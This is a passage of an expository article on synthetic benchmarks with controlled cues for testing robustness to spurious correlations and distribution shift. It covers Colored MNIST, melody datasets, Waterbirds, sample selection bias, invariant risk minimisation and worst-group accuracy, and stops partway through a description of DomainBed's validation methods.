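# Synthetic benchmarks with controlled confounders: testing robustness to distribution shift from Colored MNIST to audio

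## What a benchmark with a controlled cue measures

A benchmark with a controlled cue is a dataset for testing machine-learning models in which researchers set how often a property irrelevant to the task appears with the right answer. They train a model on data where the two are correlated, then remove or reverse the correlation and measure accuracy again. A large drop is evidence that the model was relying on the irrelevant property. Most of these datasets test classification, where the model receives an input, such as a photograph or a recording, and returns a label, such as the kind of animal or the key of a melody.

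*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can do well on this collection by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. The same can happen with sound. In *Synthia's Melody* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of melodies generated entirely by a script, networks classify melodies as major or minor. In one setup, the major melodies use a smooth sine wave and the minor ones a harsher square wave, so a network can identify the key from the waveform alone.

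The *intended feature* is the property that defines the task, here the animal's shape or the musical key. A *cue* is a property outside the task that may accompany the label, such as the landscape or the timbre (the tone colour of a sound). The association between cue and label is a *spurious correlation* when it need not hold outside the training data. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses the cue instead of the intended feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that a shortcut must also work on new data of the same kind as the training data, whereas a rule that fails on such data is overfitted.

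The intended feature depends on what people want from the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Normally the bird's body is the intended feature and the scenery is the cue, but someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would swap the two. The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those that data collection creates, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

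### Distributions, environments and ordinary training

The training distribution p_train(x, y) is the joint probability distribution of inputs x and labels y from which the training examples come. The test distribution p_test(x, y) is the one from which the evaluation examples come. *Distribution shift* means that the two differ. Spurious correlations are a narrower case, which *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formalizes by splitting the input into an intended feature and a cue. The distribution of the intended feature given the label stays the same between training and testing, while that of the cue changes. For example, cows look the same in the test images as in the training images, but they stand on different ground.

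An *environment* is a set of examples drawn under one fixed setting of the process that generates the data. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another. The link between cow and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which is a sign that grass is not a stable property of cows. Shuffling the two collections together hides this variation, but it is common practice because it makes training and test data alike.

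Most training follows *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction on example i gets worse. The formula has no term for which part of x the model uses. A rule that fails on a tenth of the examples is penalized for that tenth, whether they are a random tenth or exactly the cows on beaches.

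### Two meanings of "confounder"

Papers on these benchmarks often call the cue a confounder, which can confuse readers who know the term from statistics. In the simplest case, a statistical confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, ice-cream sales and burglaries both rise in summer because of warm weather, so the weather is the confounder.

A confounder is hard to define exactly. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, found no agreed formal definition in the literature on causal inference. The traditional definition included any variable that precedes the exposure (the supposed cause) and is associated with both the exposure and the outcome. It fails because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none. They propose instead that a variable is a confounder if it belongs to a set where adjusting for the whole set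 leaves the effect of the exposure on the outcome unconfounded, but adjusting for any smaller part of the set does not.

The cue in a benchmark usually fits neither the simple nor the careful definition of a confounder. In Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built by tinting handwritten digits red or green, the program sets the label first and then chooses the colour based on the label, with a fixed chance of a mismatch. Colour is an effect of the label, so it cannot be a common cause of the label and anything else. For the bird example, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* assumes that a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. On that assumption, the confounder in the strict sense is the bird's own characteristics, which are the feature the model is meant to use. The background, which a machine-learning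 paper would call the confounder, is only correlated with the label.

The survey recommends using "confounder" only in its causal sense. More than a year later, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still give each image a "confounder label", which is 1 if, for example, a watermark is present and 0 if it is absent. This wording causes no errors in their experiments, but a "controlled confounder" in this literature is nearly always a controlled cue.

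### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 melodies, half major and half minor. In 90% of them, the timbre agrees with the key, meaning that a sine wave plays a major melody or a square wave plays a minor one.

| | Sine wave | Square wave |
|---|---|---|
| **Major key** | 450 | 50 |
| **Minor key** | 50 | 450 |

A model that answers "major" for every sine wave and "minor" for every square wave is right on all 900 melodies in which timbre and key agree and wrong on all 100 in which they conflict.

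Lin and colleagues evaluate their networks on three test sets. The *in-distribution* set has the same link between cue and label as the training data, and the timbre-only model scores 90% on it. In the *neutral* set, timbre and key are uncorrelated, with 250 melodies for each of the four combinations of timbre and key, and the model scores 50%. The *anti-bias* set reverses the link, so 90% of the melodies are major on a square wave or minor on a sine wave, and the model scores 10%.

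The 90% on its own looks respectable, and a model that had really learned to recognise keys, with an error rate of one in ten, would get exactly the same. To see how little the figure pins down, write *a* for the accuracy on melodies where cue and label agree, *b* for the accuracy where they conflict, and *r* for the share that agree. The overall accuracy is

A = r·a + (1 − r)·b

With r = 0.9 and A = 0.9, *b* can be anything from 0 to 1. Three models with the same in-distribution score could look like this (assuming, for simplicity, that each does equally well on both keys):

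| Model | Agreeing cases (a) | Conflicting cases (b) | In-distribution | Neutral | Anti-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses timbre only | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Uses both | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Uses key only, with errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A higher score does limit how low *b* can be. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, an in-distribution accuracy of 97% would mean *b* is at least 70%. But calculating this limit requires *r*, and outside a controlled benchmark people seldom know *r*, or even which cue to worry about.

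Collecting more test data of the same kind does not reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In their training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels and location are therefore each enough to classify similar images correctly. The simple network they trained had learned location, which they discovered only when they moved the objects and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Delzer and Bender describe how the same problem arises in practice. Validation data, which developers use to choose between models, tend to contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that uses a shortcut looks good at every stage until deployment.

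If accuracy within each cell stays the same across the three test sets, the neutral score is halfway between the other two, so any two scores determine the third. The anti-bias score is still useful, because a model that learned nothing and guesses could also score 50% on the neutral set. An anti-bias score of 10% is far below chance, which means the model is following the cue.

### Worst-group accuracy

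The same two-by-two table also gives *worst-group accuracy*, which does not depend on the share of test examples in each cell. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats each combination of label and cue as a *group*. Worst-group accuracy is computed by "evaluating accuracy on each group and taking the minimum across all groups" (*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, 2025). It is 0% for the timbre-only model and 90% for the key-only model.

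Real networks show the same kind of gap. Sagawa and colleagues tested ERM on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, and got 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 90.7% on average and 64.9% in the worst group for ERM on a version with a 95% correlation. The average barely reflects the failure because the exceptions are so rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so in data with that mix a model could get all of them wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

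Sagawa and colleagues also found that the networks scored at least 99.9% on the worst group in the training data. The networks had fitted the few exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so each group has to be checked on held-out data to reveal the failure.

The measure becomes fragile when groups are small. In a test set of 1,000 with the proportions above, each conflicting cell has 50 examples, and if the true accuracy there is 50%, the standard error is about seven points. Delzer and Bender, who deliberately kept their data scarce, concluded that the shortage of such examples in validation sets made model selection unreliable. The measure can also change with the makeup of a group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* altered the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, the worst-group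 accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same approach beyond classifiers, to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) that choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. During training, a formatting cue accompanied the factual questions that call for a search. When the same cue followed a mathematics question, the agent also ran a search.

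### Four degrees of control

How much a drop in accuracy proves depends on what else differs between the cells of the table, which depends on how the researchers made the data. Barsbey and colleagues sort datasets into synthetic, semi-synthetic and naturalistic. They class Waterbirds as naturalistic, although its makers chose which bird went on which background, so four categories are more useful.

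*Fully generated data*, such as the stars and moons and the melodies, come from a program. The researcher sets the intended feature, the cue and the link between them, and can produce as many examples for each cell as the test needs. In principle, the cells differ only in ways the program specifies. But the inputs are simple, so a network's behaviour on four-second melodies may be a poor guide to its behaviour on recorded music.

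To build a benchmark with *a cue added to real data*, the researcher alters existing images or recordings, as in Colored MNIST. Delzer and Bender did this in one of their datasets by stamping a watermark on photographs of celebrities, usually making it bolder on smiling faces. The researcher controls the added cue but not whatever was already in the originals. Lin and colleagues raise this objection to earlier audio work that added artefacts such as compression or noise to speech recordings, because differences between microphones in the original recordings could still affect the result.

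*Real components recombined* means that both parts are real and only their pairing is artificial. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds this way, by placing birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another. This let them set how often waterbirds appear on water backgrounds, but they could not control what else the photographs contain or make every species equally easy to recognise.

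*Observational data* are recorded as they occur, so the researcher can only count which properties appear together. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that Delzer and Bender used, Sagawa and colleagues took hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. This is the most realistic of the four settings but the hardest to interpret, because blond men may also differ from blonde women in hair length, shade or lighting, and nobody can change the gender while holding the rest fixed. The low score is solid evidence that the model fails on one group, but weaker evidence that gender is the reason. The choice of label and cue is also open to dispute. Barsbey and colleagues describe the same dataset with gender as the intended feature and hair colour as the cue,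 which may be a slip, but the photographs are compatible with either choice.

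## Theory: how domain shift differs from sample selection bias

A model's accuracy can fall between training and testing because the inputs are produced differently, for example with a new microphone. It can also fall because of how the training examples were chosen. Lin and colleagues built both problems into their melodies, and call the first *domain shift* and the second *sample selection bias*. In both cases p_train(x, y) differs from p_test(x, y), but the remedies are mostly different.

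### Two causal graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. In the graph for domain shift, an arrow runs from the label Y to the unobserved content X₀, and another from X₀ to the observed input X. A third arrow runs to X from f, the mapping that turns content into input, which varies between domains. In the melodies, Y is the key, X₀ is the sequence of notes, and f is the waveform that plays them. Training a network on sine waves and testing it on square waves changes only f. The relation between key and notes, p(y|x₀), stays the same, but the network receives only the sound, so what it learned about p(y|x) may no longer apply.

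Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, treat medical scans the same way. The unobserved content is the patient's anatomy, which the scanner turns into an image. In one of their examples, a team trains a model to outline brain tumours on scans from a 3-tesla research machine, and hospitals then use it on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines.

The graph for sample selection bias has an arrow from Y to X and arrows from both to a variable V, which is 1 if the example enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. Castro and colleagues give an example from dermatology, where a biopsy settles whether a skin lesion is melanoma, but doctors order one only if the lesion looks suspicious. A dataset of biopsied lesions therefore misrepresents pigmented lesions in general. Inclusion in that dataset depends on appearance, which corresponds to the arrow from X to V.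 A study that recruits people partly for their symptoms and partly for their infection status, as can happen in research on COVID-19 screening by voice, would have arrows to V from both X and Y.

So f is an outside cause of the input, while V is an effect of the example. Castro and colleagues write that selection changes the data-gathering process but not the data-generating process. The missing lesions still exist and look the same, but the dataset doesn't include them.

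### How selection creates a correlation

V is a common effect of X and Y, and selecting cases by the value of a common effect can make unrelated things correlated. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins many times and records only the tosses with at least one head. In these records, a tail on the first coin always comes with a head on the second, although neither coin influences the other.

The size of the effect follows from writing the probability of "included, with label y" in two ways, for a given input x:

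p(V=1, y | x) = p(y | x, V=1) · p(V=1 | x) = p(V=1 | x, y) · p(y | x)

Dividing by p(V=1 | x) gives the label probabilities that a model sees in the selected data:

p(y | x, V=1) = p(V=1 | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(V=1 | x)

To apply this to the melodies, let x be the timbre alone. Suppose that key and timbre are independent in a large pool, with half the melodies major and half on a sine wave, so that P(major | sine) = 0.5. A researcher keeps each matched melody (major on sine, minor on square) with probability 0.9 and each mismatched one with probability 0.1. The chance that a sine melody survives is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so

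P(major | sine, V=1) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

Starting from 2,000 melodies, 500 of each combination, the researcher would get roughly the table of 1,000 melodies in the worked example above. The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so keeping 9% and 1% would produce the same correlation in a dataset a tenth of the size.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Selection does not create a spurious correlation if inclusion depends on x but not on y. In that case, p(V=1 | x, y) equals p(V=1 | x), the two terms cancel in the formula, and p(y|x) is the same in the selected data as in the population.

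Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, separates four cases on this basis. She takes the problem from econometrics, where it arises because the people who answer a survey are seldom a random sample. Heckman's work of 1979 offered a correction, which was to estimate the probability that each observation enters the sample and use that estimate to adjust the model, but it applied only to linear regression. Castro and colleagues use the same four cases and match each to a type of shift:

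| Inclusion depends on | What changes | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | Nothing | No bias | Uniform subsampling |
| Input only | p(x), but not p(y given x) | Covariate shift | Leaving out noisy scans |
| Label only | p(y), but not p(x given y) | Label shift | Balancing the classes |
| Both | p(y given x) can change | Spurious correlation | A curated benchmark |

In *covariate shift*, only the distribution of inputs changes. In *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes, but examples with a given label look the same as before. In *concept shift*, the same input would receive a different label. Castro and colleagues imagine health centres that grade the same scans on slightly different scales, and see no clear fix other than recalibrating the labels or annotating again. Selecting samples by both input and label can look like concept shift, because it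 changes p(y|x) even though everyone still agrees on what the labels mean.

These terms describe which part of the distribution changes, whereas "domain shift" and "sample selection bias" describe why it changes, so several of the names can apply to one dataset. For example, a researcher who balances the classes in a training set has both selected on the label and caused a label shift. The older literature already mixed the two kinds of term. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, covers simple covariate shift, prior probability shift (another name for label shift), sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift and source component shift.

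Which of these shifts is plausible depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Castro and colleagues take this distinction from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), by Schölkopf and colleagues. A task is *causal* if the model predicts an effect from its cause and *anticausal* if it predicts a cause from its effect. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would change an outline that a radiologist draws on a scan, so the image causes that label, but it would not change a laboratory result. When the label causes the input, a disease can become more common without looking any different, which is label shift. When the input causes the label, the population can change while the labelling rule stays fixed, which is covariate shift. The melody task is anticausal because the script picks the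 key and then writes notes to fit it.

Covariate shift leaves the relation the model has to learn unchanged, and for some methods it is harmless given enough data. Zadrozny tested this by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data and measuring errors on an unselected test set. With logistic regression, which models p(y|x) directly, the extra error due to selection shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent given the label, the error rose with more data. The logistic regression result depends on the model being flexible enough to represent the true relation. A model that is too simple fits the inputs that are common in training at the expense of rarer ones. A chapter by Kanamori and Shimodaira in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues shows that ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting is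 then heavily biased.

### Covering, aligning and reweighting

The natural remedy for domain shift is to train on data from the domains where people will use the model, for example by playing the training melodies in several timbres. Where that is impossible, researchers try to make the domains look alike. Castro and colleagues list the usual steps for scans, such as resampling images to a common resolution, normalising their brightness, or training a network to extract features that are the same in every domain. A *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN) extracts such features by adding a second network that predicts the domain from them and training the feature extractor to make those predictions fail.

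For selection, the remedy is to give each example a weight that undoes its chance of inclusion. With weight

w(x, y) = p(V=1) / p(V=1 | x, y)

the average weighted loss on the selected data equals the average loss in the population, because

Σ p(x, y | V=1) · w(x, y) · ℓ = Σ p(x, y) · ℓ

In the melody example, p(V=1) is 0.5, so each matched melody gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each mismatched one gets a weight of 5. The 900 matched melodies then have a total weight of 500, as do the 100 mismatched ones, so the weighting removes the correlation between key and timbre.

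Reweighting requires the inclusion probabilities, which the maker of a benchmark knows but few others do. If inclusion depends only on the input, researchers can estimate these probabilities without labels by comparing inputs that were included in the dataset with inputs that were not. Zadrozny's proof that reweighting works covers this case. If inclusion also depends on the label, the same estimate requires labels for the excluded examples, which researchers usually lack. Zadrozny concludes that they then cannot learn the right mapping from the selected sample unless they have further variables that account for the selection and know their values for the excluded examples too.

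Even correct weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. A common measure of that information is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 1,000 melodies, it is 360. If the researcher had kept 99% of matched melodies and 1% of mismatched ones, it would be about 40, because ten melodies would have about half the total weight.

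Liu and Ziebart (2014) warn in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that reweighting has large estimation errors when labelled data is limited and selection is strong.

Reweighting fails when some combinations never enter the data. If the researcher discards every mismatched melody, the weight for those melodies is 0.5/0, and there is no example to apply it to. A rule that uses only the timbre and a rule that uses only the key are then both right on every training example, so they perform equally well under any weights. Choosing between them requires new data or an assumption about which feature matters. For the same reason, reweighting cannot correct for a shift from sine waves to square waves if the training data contain no square waves.

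Aligning domains can also go wrong under sample selection bias. In the selected melodies, the key predicts the timbre correctly nine times out of ten, so a method that penalises features for revealing the timbre will also penalise features that reveal the key. Lin and colleagues found that, despite this conflict, DANN did better than ordinary training when the correlation was incomplete, though not when it was total.

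### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (2021), by Ye, Li and colleagues, classifies shifts by comparing the two distributions, without asking what caused the difference. ("OoD" stands for out-of-distribution.) Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with distribution p(z) in training and q(z) in testing. Some values of z occur in only one of the two environments. Call these S, and call the values that occur in both T. *Diversity shift* measures how much of the data has values in S:

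D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

*Correlation shift* measures how far the link between z and the label changes for values in T:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and their definitions assume that each label is equally common in training and testing.

For the melodies, z is the timbre, and sums replace the integrals. Training on sine waves and testing on square waves gives a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0. Training on the 90% matched set and testing on the neutral set gives a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 0.4. Testing on the anti-bias set instead gives a correlation shift of 0.8.

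Neither measure detects a change only in how common each timbre is. Suppose that 80% of the training melodies and 20% of the test melodies use a sine wave, the rest use a square wave, and timbre is unrelated to key in both sets. The diversity shift is 0 because both timbres occur in both environments, and the correlation shift is 0 because the link between timbre and label has not changed. A network could still do badly on the test set because it was trained on too few square waves.

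Photographs are not labeled with their irrelevant features, so Ye and colleagues have to estimate z. They train a network to predict whether an example comes from the training or the test environment, given both the image and its label. This requires the network to extract features whose distribution, or whose link with the label, differs between the two environments. They then estimate how these features are distributed in each environment, separate the regions where only one environment has data from those where both do, and approximate the integrals by random sampling.

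They checked the method on Colored MNIST by setting the link between colour and digit to 0.1 in training and varying it in testing. If this setting is the share of digits with a matching colour, the definition gives a correlation shift of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for test settings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which follow the right pattern, though the nonzero ones are 10 to 20% too low. When they instead made the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93 and the correlation shift stayed at 0.

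Their estimates for well-known image datasets mostly lie close to one axis or the other:

| Dataset | What differs between environments | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals that prepared tissue slides | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
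| DomainNet | Visual domains | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| NICO | Settings of animals and vehicles | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| ImageNet-V2 | No visible difference from ImageNet | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The estimates are rough. The value for Camelyon17 is above the maximum that the definition allows, with an error bar almost as large as the estimate. On PACS, a different network architecture produced values as high as 2.68. The datasets near the correlation axis are there partly because of how their splits were built. For NICO, Ye and colleagues built one training environment with 400 animals and 10 vehicles in forests, and the reverse on snow. For CelebA, they chose subsets with a similar imbalance. Their estimates describe these splits,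 and another split of the same photographs could give different values. ImageNet-V2's position is more surprising, because nobody arranged a correlation and people can hardly see a difference from the original ImageNet.

The two measures help predict which training methods work. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with 15 methods designed for distribution shift, and none was consistently better than ERM on both groups of datasets. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), one of the two best methods on the diversity group, did worse than ERM overall on the correlation group. On ImageNet-V2, where they had estimated a correlation shift, ERM scored 32.4% and RSC 28.3%. Their ranking exaggerates small differences, though, because a method gains or loses a point whenever its score falls outside ERM's standard error. On PACS that error rounded to zero, so 81.6% against 81.5% counted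 as a win.

DANN ranked below ERM on both groups, including the one dominated by diversity shift, where aligning domains ought to help. The methods in this comparison used data only from the training domains, and training a network to represent photographs and cartoons similarly does not guarantee that it will represent sketches like either.

### Where the distinction breaks down

A model can fail under domain shift without having learned a shortcut based on the cue. Lin and colleagues trained a network only on sine-wave melodies, and it labelled every square-wave melody as minor. It cannot have learned to use timbre in place of the key, because every training melody had the same timbre. More likely, whatever it used to recognise the key in sine waves did not work on square waves. A drop in accuracy on a new domain is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The neutral and anti-bias sets give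 better evidence because they contain only familiar timbres.

Both problems can also affect the same dataset. Suppose someone trains a network on the 90% matched melodies and then tests it on new recordings made with a poor microphone. If the network relies on timbre, it will do badly with either microphone on melodies where timbre and key conflict. If the microphone is the problem, accuracy will also fall on melodies where timbre and key agree. Testing all four combinations (agreeing or conflicting, old microphone or new) separates the two effects, which a single accuracy figure on the new recordings cannot do.

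The most serious difficulty is that different causal graphs can produce the same data. Instead of selecting melodies from a balanced pool, a researcher could generate 1,000 melodies, half of them major, and have a script assign the matching timbre with probability 0.9. This gives the same table on average, and the melodies within each cell come from the same distribution as before. The joint distribution p(x, y) is therefore identical, and no algorithm could tell from the dataset which procedure the researcher followed. Yet the second procedure involves no selection, because no melodies are discarded and the timbre is an effect of the label. Lin and colleagues attribute the correlation in their melodies to sample selection bias, but their description of the procedure fits assignment just as well.

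Whether a dataset was built by selection or by assignment makes no difference to a network that trains only on the finished data, but it matters to someone trying to repair the data. If it was built by selection, the missing melodies may still be in the original pool, and the remaining ones can be weighted using their inclusion probabilities. Assignment leaves no pool of excluded melodies to recover, though the same weights would still balance the four cells.

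A result in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to contradict this. They made a version of Colored MNIST by selection, giving digits random colours and keeping each coloured digit with probability 0.9 if its colour matched its label and 0.1 otherwise. For each label, the colours then had the same distribution as in the original dataset, where the program assigns colour by label. They compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to find features whose relation to the label holds in every environment. IRM did much better than ERM on the original dataset, but the two performed about equally on the selected version.

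The cause is a second difference between the datasets. In the original, the program flips a quarter of the labels at random before it chooses the colours. The digit's shape then predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, while colour does so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Using colour therefore lowers ERM's training error, however much data it gets. The selected version has no flipped labels, so shape is always right and colour is still wrong on a tenth or a fifth of the examples. With enough data, ERM does best by using shape. Assigning colours by label without flipping any labels would have given the same distribution as selection, and so the same result.

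This also limits Zadrozny's pessimism about selection on both input and label. If the full input determines the label, as the digit's shape does here, then selection that depends on x and y depends on x alone, and p(y|x) does not change. Ahuja and colleagues therefore classify their selected dataset as covariate shift. The earlier calculation, where P(major | sine) moved from 0.5 to 0.9, treated timbre as the whole input. Given the full recording, including its notes, the probability that a clearly major melody is major is 1 both before and after selection. The correlation with timbre therefore does not force a network to make errors, as long as some mismatched melodies remain in the training data. Only experiments can show whether a network trained with a limited number of these melodies learns the key or the timbre.

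## Colored MNIST: colour added to handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from it in 2019 to test IRM, with the digit's shape as the intended feature and its colour as the cue. They chose every probability used to generate the dataset, so the best score any rule could reach can be calculated before training a network.

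### The recipe

The program treats each image as follows:

1. It gives the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. It flips this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. It copies the final label into a colour code, then flips the code with probability p.
4. It colours the digit red if the code is 1 and green if the code is 0.

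The value of p is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Red digits therefore usually have the label 1 in training and 0 in the test.

A handwritten 7, for example, starts with the label 1. If the program flips that label to 0, the 7 will probably be green in training. A network that goes by colour will then get it right, while one that goes by shape will not. These flips make colour a stronger signal than shape in the training data.

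### What each rule can score

Because of the label flips, a rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that uses only colour averages 85% accuracy over the two training environments but gets 10% in the test environment.

A network could also use both. When shape and colour point to the same label, there is nothing to decide. They conflict on 32.5% of the training images, and since p averages 0.15 in training, the chance that colour is right in a conflict is

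P(colour right | conflict) = (0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 0.65

When colour and digit shape predict different labels, colour is more likely to be right. Its probability of being right is 0.57 even in the first environment, where colour is least reliable. The best rule for the pooled training data therefore makes the same predictions as colour alone and has the same accuracy, 85% in training and 10% in the test.

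### What IRM asks for

The only hint that colour is unreliable is that its link with the label varies between the training environments. To use that hint, IRM looks for a representation Φ (a transformation of the image) such that a single classifier w, applied to that representation, is the best possible classifier in every training environment at once:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e

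Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The problem is hard to solve, because checking each constraint means solving another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train networks with a simpler version, IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the whole network, and w is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty is above zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in any single environment, which means the network is too confident or not confident enough in that environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the network.

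Suppose the network's output is the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. A network that uses only colour, trained on the pooled data, will be 85% confident in its answers, so its output will be about ±1.73. In the first environment it is right only 80% of the time, so multiplying its outputs by 0.8 would lower the loss. In the second it is right 90% of the time, and the best multiplier is about 1.27. The slope is not zero in either environment, so the penalty is positive. A network that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both environments. If it is also 75% confident, no multiplier improves it in either environment, and its penalty is zero.

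The objective keeps the ordinary loss term because a network that outputs zero for every image also has no penalty. For the colour-only network, the losses in the two environments add up to about 0.85 and the squared slopes to 0.015. For the shape-only network, the losses add up to about 1.12 and the slopes are zero. The shape-only network has the lower total only if the penalty weight λ is above roughly 19, so with a smaller weight the IRMv1 objective itself favours colour over shape.

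### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained fully connected networks and averaged ten runs. The last two rows of the table are the calculated scores from above.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Colour only | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 |

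ERM's training accuracy is higher than 85%, although no rule can average more than that on new images from the training environments. The network had probably memorised some of the training images whose labels disagreed with their colour. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, as Arjovsky and colleagues do not discuss it.

ERM's test accuracy is also higher than the 10% that colour alone would give, so the model must have used shape for some images. Shape and colour conflict on 70% of the test images, and shape is nearly always right in these cases. Following shape in about one conflict in nine would raise accuracy from 10% to 17%. Doing so would also lower accuracy on new images from the training environments to about 84%, which suggests that memorised labels account for about three points of the 87.4% training accuracy.

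IRM's accuracy was nearly 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test. The fairest comparison is with the greyscale network, which cannot use colour and reached 73.0% in the test. IRM came within about six points of that without anyone specifying which property to ignore. Its accuracy still fell by four points between training and testing, so colour probably still had some influence. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output. The curves for the different environments were closer together under IRM than under ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images fall there for the penalty to work well.

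### Who chose the penalty weight?

The experimenter has to set λ and the schedule, which is the number of training steps before the penalty takes full effect. In a separate experiment with simulated numerical data, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ using one of the training environments. They do not say which data they used to choose it for Colored MNIST.

This matters because validation data from the training environments would favour the wrong network. A network that classifies by colour scores 85% on such data, while one that identifies every shape correctly scores 75%, so validation accuracy falls as IRM works better. Using the test environment for validation would solve the problem, but a developer with access to it would already know how the colours change.

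Two of the four people who proposed IRM went on to study this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a collection of code and datasets for comparing training methods under equal conditions. They compared nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn for testing. For every method and test environment they tried 20 random settings, with λ for IRM anywhere from 0.1 to 100,000, and they repeated the whole study three times. This took 45,900 networks. They then chose among the settings in three ways:

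- **Training-domain validation** keeps the network with the best accuracy on held-back images from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, repeats this for each environment, and keeps the settings with the best average.
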